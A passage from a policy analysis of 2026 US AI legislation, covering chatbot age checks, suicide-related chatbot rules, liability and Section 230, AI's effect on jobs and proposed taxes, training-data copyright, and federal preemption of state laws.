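*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that companies were also seeking wording in state laws that would exempt some of their key products. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a package in September that limits chatbot sessions and requires independent audits of developers' compliance with child-safety rules, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). In Utah, the House Speaker had promised to move Doug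 Fiefia's companion chatbot bill forward, but Gluck and Fryc list it as inactive.

### Ways of checking a user's age

No age-check method is accurate, private and hard to evade at once. The table compares the main options in general terms because error rates depend on the product and its users.

| Method | Main source of error | Privacy cost | Easy way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed birth date | Nobody checks the answer | Very low | Type another date |
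| Government ID | Some adults have no current ID | High, because it reveals name, birth date and often address | Borrow a relative's ID, unless the company also matches a face |
| Bank or card record | Some adults have no account, and some minors have cards | Fairly high, because it ties chats to a financial identity | Use a parent's card |
| App store or operating system account | Depends on how well the store checked | Lower if the chatbot company receives only an age bracket | Use an adult's phone or account |
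| Face scan that estimates age | Often wrong for people near 18 | Moderate, because it needs an image but no name | Ask an older friend to sit for the scan |
| Estimate from past conversations | Adults can write like teenagers, and the reverse | Moderate to high, because software analyses private chats | Imitate an adult |

The GUARD Act does not accept a birth date alone as proof of age. It does not mention face scans, but its "commercially reasonable" category might include them if they can identify adults with "reasonable certainty", which the bill does not define numerically.

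A company can combine methods, for example by estimating everyone's age from a face scan and requesting an ID only from people who look younger than 25. It can also have a separate firm check the ID and report only that the user is over 18. The chatbot company never learns the user's name, though the checking firm will still have it unless it deletes the record.

App-store checks are attractive because a family would go through them once rather than separately for each product. They would also give Apple and Google more control over who can use their competitors' chatbots.

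### What a 5% error rate does to a million users

Suppose a million people, 200,000 of them minors, try to use a companion chatbot, and its age check wrongly rejects 5% of adults and wrongly accepts 5% of minors. All these figures are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic.

- Adults wrongly rejected: 800,000 × 0.05 = 40,000
- Minors wrongly accepted: 200,000 × 0.05 = 10,000
- Minors correctly stopped: 200,000 − 10,000 = 190,000

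The check would keep out most children but also turn away 40,000 adults. Many of those adults could appeal by showing an ID, though they would then give up the privacy that a face scan was supposed to preserve.

The result depends heavily on how many users are minors. If only 50,000 of the million were under 18, the same check would stop 47,500 of them and wrongly reject 47,500 adults. An age check therefore makes more sense for a role-play app popular with teenagers than for a service whose users are nearly all adults.

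A company could tighten the check by rejecting anyone who looks under 25. In the example with 200,000 minors, suppose this cut the share of minors wrongly accepted to 1%, or 2,000, but raised the share of adults wrongly rejected to 20%, or 160,000. The company would admit 8,000 fewer minors and turn away 120,000 more adults. With fines of $250,000 per violation for admitting minors and none for turning away adults, it would have a strong incentive to tighten the check.

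Minors could also get past the original check by borrowing an adult's card or phone. If 15% of the 190,000 it stopped did so, another 28,500 would get in, nearly three times as many as the software let through by mistake. The check would still keep out about 160,000 of the 200,000. Whether that protects them depends on what they do next. Some would stop using companions, while others might find an obscure foreign product with no safeguards.

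### Privacy, speech and parents' choices

EFF mainly objects that adults would have to hand over sensitive information to use a lawful product. In its response to the revised bill, EFF gave the example of a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. The family could have to pass an age check tied to personal or financial records before using the service.

The bill's data rules partly address privacy concerns about age checks. A company may collect only what it needs to verify that a user is an adult or comply with the law, must encrypt the data when sending it, and may not sell or share it. But the bill lets companies keep data for as long as compliance reasonably requires, which a cautious lawyer could read as permission to hold proof of age for years. New York's new law is stricter. It requires companies to delete the data after the check and offer at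 least one method that needs no government ID, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Congress could copy both rules without weakening the ban on minors.

Age checks also raise a constitutional problem, because they burden adults who want to read or speak anonymously. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify users' ages, largely because states may keep such sexual material from children. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to create a new category of speech that states could keep from minors.

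The GUARD Act falls between the two cases, so *Paxton* does not settle whether it is constitutional. Its rules on sexual content resemble the Texas law, but most conversations with a companion are not obscene, and a chatbot that plays a wizard or a best friend looks more like a video game. The government would have a better argument if it could show that the act regulates how the product behaves rather than which ideas children encounter.

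Free-market critics put more weight on parents. The Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* predicts a "surveillance regime" with little improvement in child safety. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank generally wary of technology regulation, argues in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that a ban for all minors ignores the difference between a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old. A later ITIF paper, Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), recommends parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

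Supporters reply, as Moore's office did, that children should not learn to treat this technology "the same as real-life human interactions". On that view, the relationship itself is harmful, so even a safer version would be a bad idea. This is as much a moral judgement about childhood as a claim about evidence, and there is too little research on long-term effects to prove or refute it. But a rule for people under 16, with parental consent at 16 and 17, would address much of the objection about maturity and still cover the age at which Sewell Setzer died.

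### A ban on discussing suicide methods

The alliance's published version of the poll item on suicide methods did not limit the ban to minors or define "discussing". How that word is defined matters a great deal to a teenager in trouble.

Suppose a 16-year-old tells a chatbot that she has decided how to kill herself and has what she needs in her room. The most dangerous replies would confirm that the plan would work, improve it or help her hide it, and no serious participant in the debate defends such replies. A company could most simply prevent them with software that detects any mention of a method, ends the conversation and displays a hotline number.

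That would also prevent some of the most useful replies. Crisis counsellors routinely ask whether a person has a plan and access to the means, because keeping the means away from a suicidal person can save a life. A chatbot that could not discuss the subject could not ask a suicidal girl to give the means to her mother, or keep talking with her until she had. If she took the sudden end of the conversation as a rejection, she might not ask anyone for help again. A girl asking how to help a friend who had described a plan could also be blocked.

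Supporters of a strict ban can answer part of this by pointing out that chatbots are not counsellors and that their safeguards have failed in long conversations, as OpenAI has admitted. A company may be unable to train a model to discuss suicide methods helpfully without it sometimes discussing them harmfully, and a crude rule that works every time might save more lives than a subtle one that sometimes fails. Nobody has published a trial comparing the two approaches with suicidal teenagers, and such a trial would be very difficult to run ethically.

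Existing laws and bills are mostly narrower than the poll item. The GUARD Act punishes companies whose chatbots solicit, induce or coerce suicide. It would allow a supportive conversation about a plan, but it might also miss a chatbot that supplied information about methods without encouraging anyone to use it. New York's 2025 law makes companies detect suicidal thoughts and "promptly direct users to crisis service providers", according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. A referral alone also has limits, since ChatGPT gave Adam Raine a hotline number several times and then continued the conversation.

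A better rule would forbid instructions, encouragement and help with concealment, and expressly permit questions about immediate danger and advice on removing the means. It could also require the company to offer a live transfer to a human counsellor. Such a rule would be harder to write and enforce than a ban on a topic, but closer to what the parents wanted the chatbots to do.

Free-speech objections are stronger against the broad ban. Adults can lawfully buy books that discuss suicide methods, and novelists, nurses and researchers have ordinary reasons to ask about them. If courts treat chatbot replies as speech, they would probably apply the most demanding constitutional test to a ban on a whole subject. A law against encouraging a vulnerable person to die by suicide is easier to defend. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld a young woman's manslaughter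 conviction for pressing her boyfriend to go through with his suicide, and rejected her free-speech defence.

### Making companies pay

Under liability law, companies decide how to make a chatbot safe and pay damages if they choose badly. Families can already sue under state law. Hawley and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to let them sue under federal law too. According to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's summary, the bill would make AI companies liable for products they had not designed with reasonable care. The centre presents it as a companion to the GUARD Act, which has no such remedy for families.

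The first question in a product liability case is whether the law treats the item as a product. The plaintiff then usually argues that the design was defective, that the company failed to warn users, or both. In Garcia's case, Judge Anne Conway accepted that Character.AI could be a product so far as the complaint concerned the app's design.

To decide whether a product's design was defective, many courts ask whether its risks outweighed its benefits and whether a safer design was practical. A family might argue that Character.AI could have ended a romantic role play when a 14-year-old wrote about suicide. The company might reply that such a safeguard would also have interrupted harmless fiction. Federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later fix, such as the company's decision to stop open-ended chats with minors, to prove that the earlier product was defective. They may admit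 evidence of the fix to show that a safer design was feasible, if the company denies that.

A failure-to-warn claim depends on what the company knew or should have known. Furniss's son downloaded Character.AI when the App Store rated it for ages 12 and over, and a parent could argue that a warning about sexual or suicidal conversations would have changed the family's decision. The claim is weaker if the parent never saw the app's page or would have allowed the download anyway.

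Causation is often the hardest part to prove. The family must show that the defect contributed to the death. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that broke the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the death, with exceptions such as when the defendant had a special duty to prevent it. In California, where the Raines are suing, a defect need only be a "substantial factor" in the harm, not its sole cause. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts therefore do not defeat the case by themselves, but OpenAI can argue that he would have died even without ChatGPT.

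States can also sue under consumer protection law. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had hurt children and deceived adults, Levy reported. A state that proves deception may not have to show what caused any individual death, which could make these suits easier to win than the families' cases.

### Section 230 and the speech defence

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of material that someone else supplied. For example, it protects Facebook when a user posts a libel. A chatbot's replies are harder to describe as someone else's material, because the company's own model generates them. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it first tried to have Garcia's case dismissed.

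Courts had already narrowed Section 230's protection in cases about older products. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed crash. Their claim was about Snap's design and did not depend on anything a user had posted. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations to a ten-year-old were the company's own expression, so Section 230 did not apply.

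Under *Anderson*, a company that insists a chatbot's words are its own protected speech will find it harder to claim that they came from somebody else. It can still plead the two defences in the alternative, and the speech defence has a substantial history. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide. The industry argues that allowing such claims would make every novelist and songwriter responsible for the most fragile member of the audience.

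A chatbot, unlike a song, responds to its user, which helps the families' case. ChatGPT replied to Adam's own description of his plan, whereas Osbourne sang the same words to everyone and knew nothing about the listener. Conway left the speech question open, and because Garcia's case settled, no appeals court will rule on it there. The consolidated cases in San Francisco may produce a more authoritative answer, but that could take years.

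Free-market conservatives also worry about cost and uncertainty. The White House framework warned Congress against open-ended liability, and the Reason Foundation faulted the GUARD Act for offering no "safe harbor" to developers who test their products and respond to known risks. Under a safe harbour, a company that followed specified steps would be immune from certain claims. Supporters of liability can reply that under a reasonable-care standard, careful companies can already defend themselves by showing a jury what they tested. But a safe harbour would let companies know in advance which steps protect them. It would also write today's idea of good practice into law, which is risky when the products change so quickly.

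The alliance's poll item on "inaccurate" information went further than the reasonable-care standard because it made no exception for careful companies. If the alliance wants a rule that strict, it would need to justify a much larger burden on developers than the suicide cases require.

A right to sue may also be of little use if a user agreement removes it or limits the damages, as Character.AI tried to do with Furniss. In November Hawley and Durbin introduced a bill to stop companies from forcing cases about children harmed online into private arbitration through agreements signed in advance. Mollenkamp reported that Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University, told senators that a right ending in secret arbitration was "a right in name only". Durbin retires in January, so that bill and the AI LEAD Act will each need a new lead Democratic sponsor if they have not passed by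 then.

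## What the alliance wants for workers

The alliance has published a set of aims on work, with hardly any detail about the laws that would achieve them. It does not appear to have endorsed a bill about jobs, though it has endorsed one to keep children off companion chatbots.

### Broad aims

The alliance's workforce pillar, as Littlejohn sets it out, includes a promise to "incentivize innovation that augments human labor". A tool augments labour if it makes workers more capable instead of replacing them. "Incentivize" is the only word in the passage that points to a policy, and it could mean a tax credit, a research grant or a preference in government purchasing. The alliance also appeals to property rights on behalf of creators, but it doesn't say whether AI companies should need permission to train on a book or only have to pay for it. Its complaint about costs passed on to communities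 probably refers to data centres, though it doesn't mention them.

Later statements added little. A week after the launch, Janet Kelly told Macias that policymakers must focus on workers and creators as well as children, but she proposed no rule for workers or creators. In her September op-ed for the Washington Examiner, she asked for a "hard commitment" that AI creates work, because "the dignity of work is the backbone of families and communities". She also imagined a family business with the same tools as a Fortune 500 company, which would benefit the owner but would not necessarily lead to more hiring.

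It is hard to see who could give such a commitment. OpenAI doesn't control whether its customers keep their staff. An employer can promise to keep its own, but if AI helps it win business from a competitor, the competitor may lay people off. Only a government could come close to guaranteeing work across the economy, by paying for jobs when private ones disappear, but few conservatives want that.

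The Alliance for a Better Future says its launch video warns that unchecked AI could "destroy jobs", but the alliance published no poll results on the subject. An August Gallup survey, cited in Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), found that 27% of respondents worried that technology could soon make their job obsolete. By comparison, 83% of likely voters told the alliance's pollster they were concerned about AI, so many people who worry about AI probably don't expect it to take their own job.

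### What the employment figures show

National totals do not yet show mass displacement. HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000. More than a year earlier, *Beyond Anecdotes* (2025), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, had described AI as "showing up everywhere except in the jobs data", and the unemployment rate still fits that description.

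Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month, so companies have blamed AI for fewer than one in 300 of those job losses.

The reasons companies give for layoffs are a poor measure of displacement, because companies choose which reason to give. A company that hired too many people in a boom may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Another that replaced people with software may call it "restructuring" to avoid bad publicity. Nobody knows which kind of misreporting is more common.

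A company can also cut jobs without laying anyone off. If it employs 1,000 customer service agents, 15% of whom leave each year, and stops replacing them, it will have about 722 agents after two years, a loss of about 278 jobs with no layoffs. Layoff counts also exclude freelancers, such as an illustrator whose clients switch to an image generator, because they have no employer to lay them off.

Young people may bear most of a hiring freeze. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Other causes, such as the end of a hiring boom in technology, may explain part of the drop, but comparing what happened to similar workers is a better method than asking companies for their reasons.

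A count of layoffs also leaves out new jobs. Goldman estimates that construction tied to data centres has 319,000 more jobs than the trend would predict, which is more than all the layoffs attributed to AI. The two figures don't cancel out, however, because much construction work ends when the building is finished, and a laid-off graphic designer can't easily become an electrician.

The evidence is clearer for call centre workers, whose jobs chatbots directly affect. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Moving call centres abroad cannot explain a fall in the worldwide total, but customers' growing use of apps and websites may have contributed. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved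 on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Unemployment statistics do not count people who move to lower-paid jobs.

AI therefore seems to be hurting workers in particular occupations, and perhaps new graduates, without yet raising national unemployment. This supports the alliance's concern about work more than it supports the bleakest reading of its launch video.

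### Reporting AI-related layoffs

Congress has mostly responded by trying to collect better data, so the alliance is not alone in lacking a tougher plan. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills on the subject in the year to 15 March 2026, all mainly about measurement or training.

Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sponsor the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. The bill would require companies and federal agencies to report every quarter on job cuts, new roles and retraining that result from AI, according to Print & Promo Marketing's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Transparency on AI-Driven Job Losses*. Experts quoted in the article warned that unclear definitions could make the law hard to enforce.

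Suppose a bank buys software that does 40% of a paralegal's work, then merges two legal departments and lays off 30 people. The bank could plausibly attribute almost any number of those layoffs to AI, and a regulator could not prove it wrong. More factual questions might work better, such as which tools the bank introduced in each department and how many people worked there before and after. Researchers could then estimate AI's effect on jobs themselves.

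Two Republican and two Democratic senators took a broader approach in the AI Workforce PREPARE Act of December 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, the bill would draw on existing federal surveys, voluntary industry reports and the notices that large employers must already file before mass layoffs. Those notices would still miss small cuts and jobs that employers leave unfilled. The bill also calls for occupational forecasts with stated levels of uncertainty.

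Senator Mark Warner has a less demanding bill with Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican. The *Workforce Transparency Act* (2026) would create a secure system for sharing data on AI, and its summary describes AI as "primarily changing the nature of jobs rather than directly eliminating jobs". Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed it. They may want better evidence, but they also have an interest in that description and in a law that doesn't make them publish layoff counts. The alliance is not listed as an endorser.

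Reporting would probably be the easiest available measure for the alliance to support, because it costs little and Hawley also wrote the GUARD Act, though reporting alone doesn't protect workers.

### Taxes on AI companies

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, goes much further. In his 2025 roadmap for AI, he proposed a fund "fueled by contributions from leading AI companies". His Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced on 24 September 2026, would turn those contributions into taxes on digital advertising revenue, AI usage (measured by the data that systems generate) and AI companies' "excess profits".

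The money would go into an AI Horizon Fund, which would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time. A council of AI experts, including some from labour and higher education, would oversee it. The fund would pay for small-business programmes and for paid service leading to careers that rely on human judgement or physical presence. The bill would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of wages for 26 weeks. Someone who had earned $1,000 a week would receive at least $19,500 over that period. At that rate, $30 billion would support about 1.5 million people, or more if the fund only topped up existing state benefits.

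The senator's office did not tell Roll Call how much the taxes would raise, so nobody can yet judge whether the fund could repay the Treasury and meet its commitments. The bill had no co-sponsors at that point. Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) lists prominent supporters, including Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft. Sean O'Brien, the president of the Teamsters union, praised the bill's focus on "the dignity of work", a phrase Janet Kelly had used in her op-ed three weeks earlier.

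A House bill comes closer to the "hard commitment" she wants. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed in August to tax large AI companies and spend the money on jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. One of his co-sponsors is Valerie Foushee, who introduced the House version of the GUARD Act, which the alliance supports.

Under the bill described in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a company would owe the higher of two taxes, one on tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, and one on its AI revenue. When unemployment is 5% or less, the rates would be 2% of the tokens' value and 3% of revenue. For example, a company with $4 billion in AI revenue might have tokens worth $10 billion because it gives many away. Its token tax would be $200 million and its revenue tax $120 million, so it would owe $200 million. Officials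 would first have to agree on the value of the tokens it gave away.

Both rates would rise with unemployment, so nobody would need to decide whether AI caused a particular layoff. However, the tax would also rise in a recession that had nothing to do with AI, and it might never rise in cases like those in Revelio's study, where workers found new jobs at lower pay.

Other Democrats have proposed taxes that also address the burden on communities. Osmonbekov reports that Senator Ron Wyden wants a new excise tax and different tax treatment for data centres, with some of the revenue going to displaced workers. Senator Elizabeth Warren would base a tax partly on the energy data centres use. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists water fees and property taxes on data centres as further options. These would charge companies for local costs more directly than a tax on tokens.

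The alliance would find it awkward to support any of this. Its Republican allies dislike new taxes on business, and its election advertisement in Kansas attacked Bernie Sanders, whose bill would take a 50% stake in large AI companies for the public. A levy could also raise prices for the family businesses that Janet Kelly wants AI to help. But the alliance has not suggested another way to pay for retraining.

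### Tax incentives and the difficulty of steering technology

Tax credits fit the alliance's language better. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, have proposed giving companies a credit for 30% of what they spend on training staff to use AI, up to $2,500 per employee each year. A company could still claim the credit for training half its staff while laying off the rest.

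A credit for tools that augment labour would be harder to write, because the same tool can help workers and reduce the number an employer needs. Software that suggests answers to a call-centre agent makes her job easier. If it also lets eight agents do the work of ten, two may lose their jobs, unless lower prices bring in enough new customers to keep all ten busy. An official would have to predict the effect on jobs before approving the credit, and software companies would describe their products as assistants in order to qualify.

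Economists who doubt that governments can steer technology often point to cash machines. James Bessen has shown that the number of American bank tellers kept growing for decades after the machines arrived, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Teller jobs declined later, as customers moved to online banking, so a law against replacing tellers with the machines would have targeted the wrong technology. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, expects AI to bring "creative destruction", in which some jobs disappear as new industries grow. On this view, a tax on automation would slow the productivity growth that eventually pays for higher wages.

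The best reply is that the law already steers technology, and in the wrong direction. Bill Gates, quoted by Osmonbekov, complained that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". An employer owes $6,120 in payroll tax on an $80,000 salary, but none on an $80,000 software subscription. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo used an economic model to estimate that ideal tax rates on labour and capital would raise employment by about 4%.

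Taxing labour and capital equally, one of the 34 options Ramzanali lists, would remove such a bias without requiring officials to judge individual tools. The alliance could defend it as a matter of fairness. But it would not guarantee that AI creates work, because an employer will buy software that can do a whole job for a hundredth of the salary, whatever the payroll tax is.

### Payment for training data

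The alliance's property argument is strongest for authors, artists and musicians. They own copyrights, and AI companies have copied their work to train models that may compete with them. The companies reply that this is fair use, an exception in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission.

Two federal judges largely accepted that defence in June 2025. However, William Alsup objected to Anthropic's library of pirated books, and Vince Chhabria suggested that large numbers of AI-generated works could unlawfully dilute the market for human ones. The law professor Edward Lee (2025) criticised both points and told senators that Congress should wait for the higher courts. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The settlement concerned pirated copies, so it did not establish a right to payment for training.

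Creators first need to know whether a company used their work. In February 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, addressed this with the CLEAR Act, which would make companies disclose the copyrighted works in their training data. In Schiff's announcement (2026), a union of film and theatre workers said its members "must be fairly compensated". The bill would help them ask for payment but would not set a price.

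Congress could go further and require a licence, perhaps through a collecting society that charges AI companies and divides the money, as similar bodies do for songs on the radio. A licence at $3,000 a book would cost a developer that trained on ten million books $30 billion, more than a start-up could pay, though a few giant companies might manage it. At $10 a book, the developer would owe $100 million, but most authors would barely notice the payment.

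The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, welcomed the White House framework's acknowledgement that AI policy should respect intellectual property. That principle is as general as the Alliance for a Better Future's own, and a company that believes training AI on copyrighted work is fair use could agree with it.

Copyright would do much less for ordinary employees than for creators, although the alliance groups them together. Employers usually own the recordings of call-centre agents' conversations that are used to train chatbots, as well as the code that programmers write at work. A stronger property right would therefore pay the employer, and workers would receive a share only if their contract, their union or a new labour law provided for one.

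## The alliance's terms for a federal law that overrides the states

Congress has not passed the bills on jobs and training data that might help workers and creators, while the states have kept legislating. The alliance's aims therefore depend heavily on whether Congress leaves state laws in place. Its founders settled on their terms for a federal law that overrides the states in September 2025, six months before the launch, with the slogan "no preemption without protection".

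### The argument behind the slogan

Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. State laws are now the main legal protection that Americans have against harm from AI.
2. Congress has been slow to pass protections of its own.
3. If Congress cancels state laws first, people will have less protection, perhaps for years.
4. Congress may therefore override state laws only to the extent that it enacts strong protections itself.

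The first premise is mostly right. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, counted nearly 100 state measures on AI across 38 states. But the families who sued Character.AI and OpenAI relied largely on ordinary state law about negligence and defective products. Most preemption proposals would leave that law alone, so they would remove only part of what the states provide.

On the second premise, Congress has acted, but slowly. In May 2025 it criminalized publishing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, and the House passed its children's package this June. The founders' request was also fairly normal. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied how Congress had treated earlier technologies and found that it does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement. The same research partly supports the other side, because Congress's usual reasons for preemption included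 stopping conflicting state laws from splitting a national industry.

The slogan also leaves out a bargaining argument. Much of the industry wants preemption more than anything else from Congress, and once companies have it, they have less reason to accept new rules. Senator Blackburn took a similar position in 2025, when she abandoned the moratorium deal and insisted that federal protections come before any block on the states (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*).

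The slogan leaves open how closely the federal protection must match the state protections Congress overrides. On a strict reading, Congress could override state chatbot laws only by passing a good federal chatbot law. On a looser reading, it could override them in return for a package that left families better off overall, even if the package dealt mainly with something else. The wording in Littlejohn's account, "to the extent that", suggests the strict reading, but politicians usually bargain over packages. Whether some of the 2026 proposals meet the alliance's terms depends on which reading is used.

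### The case for overriding the states first

On 28 January 2026 more than 40 free-market and industry groups asked Congress to do things in the opposite order. Their letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), called for a limited period of preemption while Congress worked out a lasting national framework. (One signatory, the Alliance for the Future, is a different organisation from the Alliance for a Better Future.)

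The signatories argued that a patchwork of state rules raises costs that large firms can absorb and start-ups cannot. They offered no estimate of these costs, which depend on how much the rules differ. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot start-up with $5 million in revenue operates in 20 states that regulate AI, and complying with one state's law costs $100,000. If the laws had nothing in common, the start-up would spend $2 million, or 40% of its revenue. If most of the work carried over and each further state cost only $20,000, it would spend $480,000, or just under 10%. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, even $2 million would be only 0.04%.

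Opponents say the state laws overlap a great deal. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a coalition of unions, consumer groups and children's advocates told Congress that the states had deliberately harmonised their few regulatory laws and that the feared patchwork "has not materialized". According to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Matt Schruers, whose trade association signed the January letter, gave a counterexample at a debate on 1 December. He pointed to laws that require companies to verify ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep. These requirements are in tension, but a company can often satisfy both by checking a document and then deleting it, as New York's new chatbot law requires. The argument about start-ups is also weak for laws on the most advanced models,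 since California's law applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Conservatives may find the next point more persuasive. AI products cross state lines freely, so "a small number of states" could in effect set the rules for everyone, and a parent in Texas cannot vote out a California legislator. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill the White House opposed, replied at the December debate that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can learn from. That is a good reason to let states go first, but Texans would still have no vote on California's rules if those rules reached Texas. A national rule would address that complaint, and the alliance's slogan allows Congress to set one provided it protects people.

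The signatories also warned that fragmented regulation puts the country at a disadvantage against global competitors. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, published by the New York State Senate, counters that China regulates AI nationally far more than the United States does and has been catching up anyway. Neither side can say much about regulation in general, since the effect depends on the rule. Long delays before the release of a new model might slow American research, but keeping 14-year-olds away from romantic chatbots would not. The argument about China therefore supports preempting some rules on how companies build advanced models, but gives little reason to preempt rules on chatbots for children.

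The signatories denied that they wanted AI left unregulated, saying that existing laws and agencies would still apply. The Daily Signal's *Tech Neutrality Lets Big Tech Off the Hook* responded by comparing AI to cars, which are subject to seatbelt and traffic-light laws as well as general laws against bad behaviour. General laws mostly work after harm is done, so a court can make a company pay for a child's death that a design rule might have prevented.

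The camps are closer than their slogans suggest. The day after the alliance launched, many of the same free-market groups wrote to Congress in support of the White House framework. In the letter (Independent Women, 2026), they acknowledged "an important role for the states" in enforcing their own laws on child protection, fraud and consumer rights. They opposed restrictive and inconsistent state policy on AI, so the dispute is largely about whether states may write rules specifically for AI.

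### The preemption bill that the alliance endorsed

The clearest example of the alliance applying its principle came on 22 April 2026, when Kelly and Estes endorsed Senator Blackburn's discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. In their statement, printed in the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), they said the draft handled "difficult issues like preemption with care and thoughtfulness". They called it "the strongest foundation Congress has produced to build on", which suggests they expected changes.

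Other supporters quoted in the release said that Blackburn's draft incorporated the Kids Online Safety Act and the GUARD Act, Kelly's two requests to Congress that month. They said it would also let state attorneys general and private individuals sue the developers of harmful AI systems, and that it addressed the use of copyrighted work to train AI. Few bills could have come closer to what the alliance wanted, and the endorsement shows that the alliance will accept some preemption if it gets enough in return. Kelly and Estes did not say which state laws they were willing to see overridden.

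Other conservatives were setting similar terms. In *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs*, Mike Davis, founder of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, told the South Shore Press that companies wanting preemption had to deal with children, conservatives, communities and creators. This is a version of the looser reading, in which Congress has to satisfy a list of groups but doesn't have to match each state law it removes.

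### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a very different proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI models and how companies deploy them.

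In return, the largest developers, with more than $500 million in revenue, would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks. The draft defines such a risk as a foreseeable danger of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Developers would also have to report serious safety incidents, and could owe up to $1 million a day for breaking the rules. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would license independent auditors to check developers' work. The center would receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

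The difficult word in the draft is "development", which it defines to include training a model, adjusting it afterwards and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, examined the word in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the most detailed analysis of the draft. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice as well as at its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on the sale of certain meat because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only federal law could regulate.

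Suppose a state requires chatbot operators to ensure that their chatbots never encourage a child to self-harm. Although the law mentions only operators, a company that can comply only by retraining its model could argue that the state has regulated development. State laws requiring an age check or an hourly reminder would probably survive, because a company can add these to an app without changing the model. The measure the alliance has backed most clearly, keeping minors off companion chatbots, would therefore be less likely to be overridden than rules on what chatbots may say about suicide.

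The coalition that wrote to Congress on 18 June went further and claimed that companies could recast almost any rule on an AI system's behaviour as a rule on development. It also warned that legal costs might lead a state attorney general with a small budget to drop a case against a very rich company, even if the state would probably have won.

Applying the strict reading of the alliance's test to the draft, subject by subject, gives a mixed result.

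| Subject | What the states could lose for three years | What the draft offers instead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced models | Laws in California, New York and Illinois on safety plans and incident reports | Similar duties, with federal rule-making and licensed auditors | Passes |
| Children | Texas's ban on developing AI that poses as a child in sexual conversations, and perhaps many chatbot laws | No child-safety provisions | Fails |
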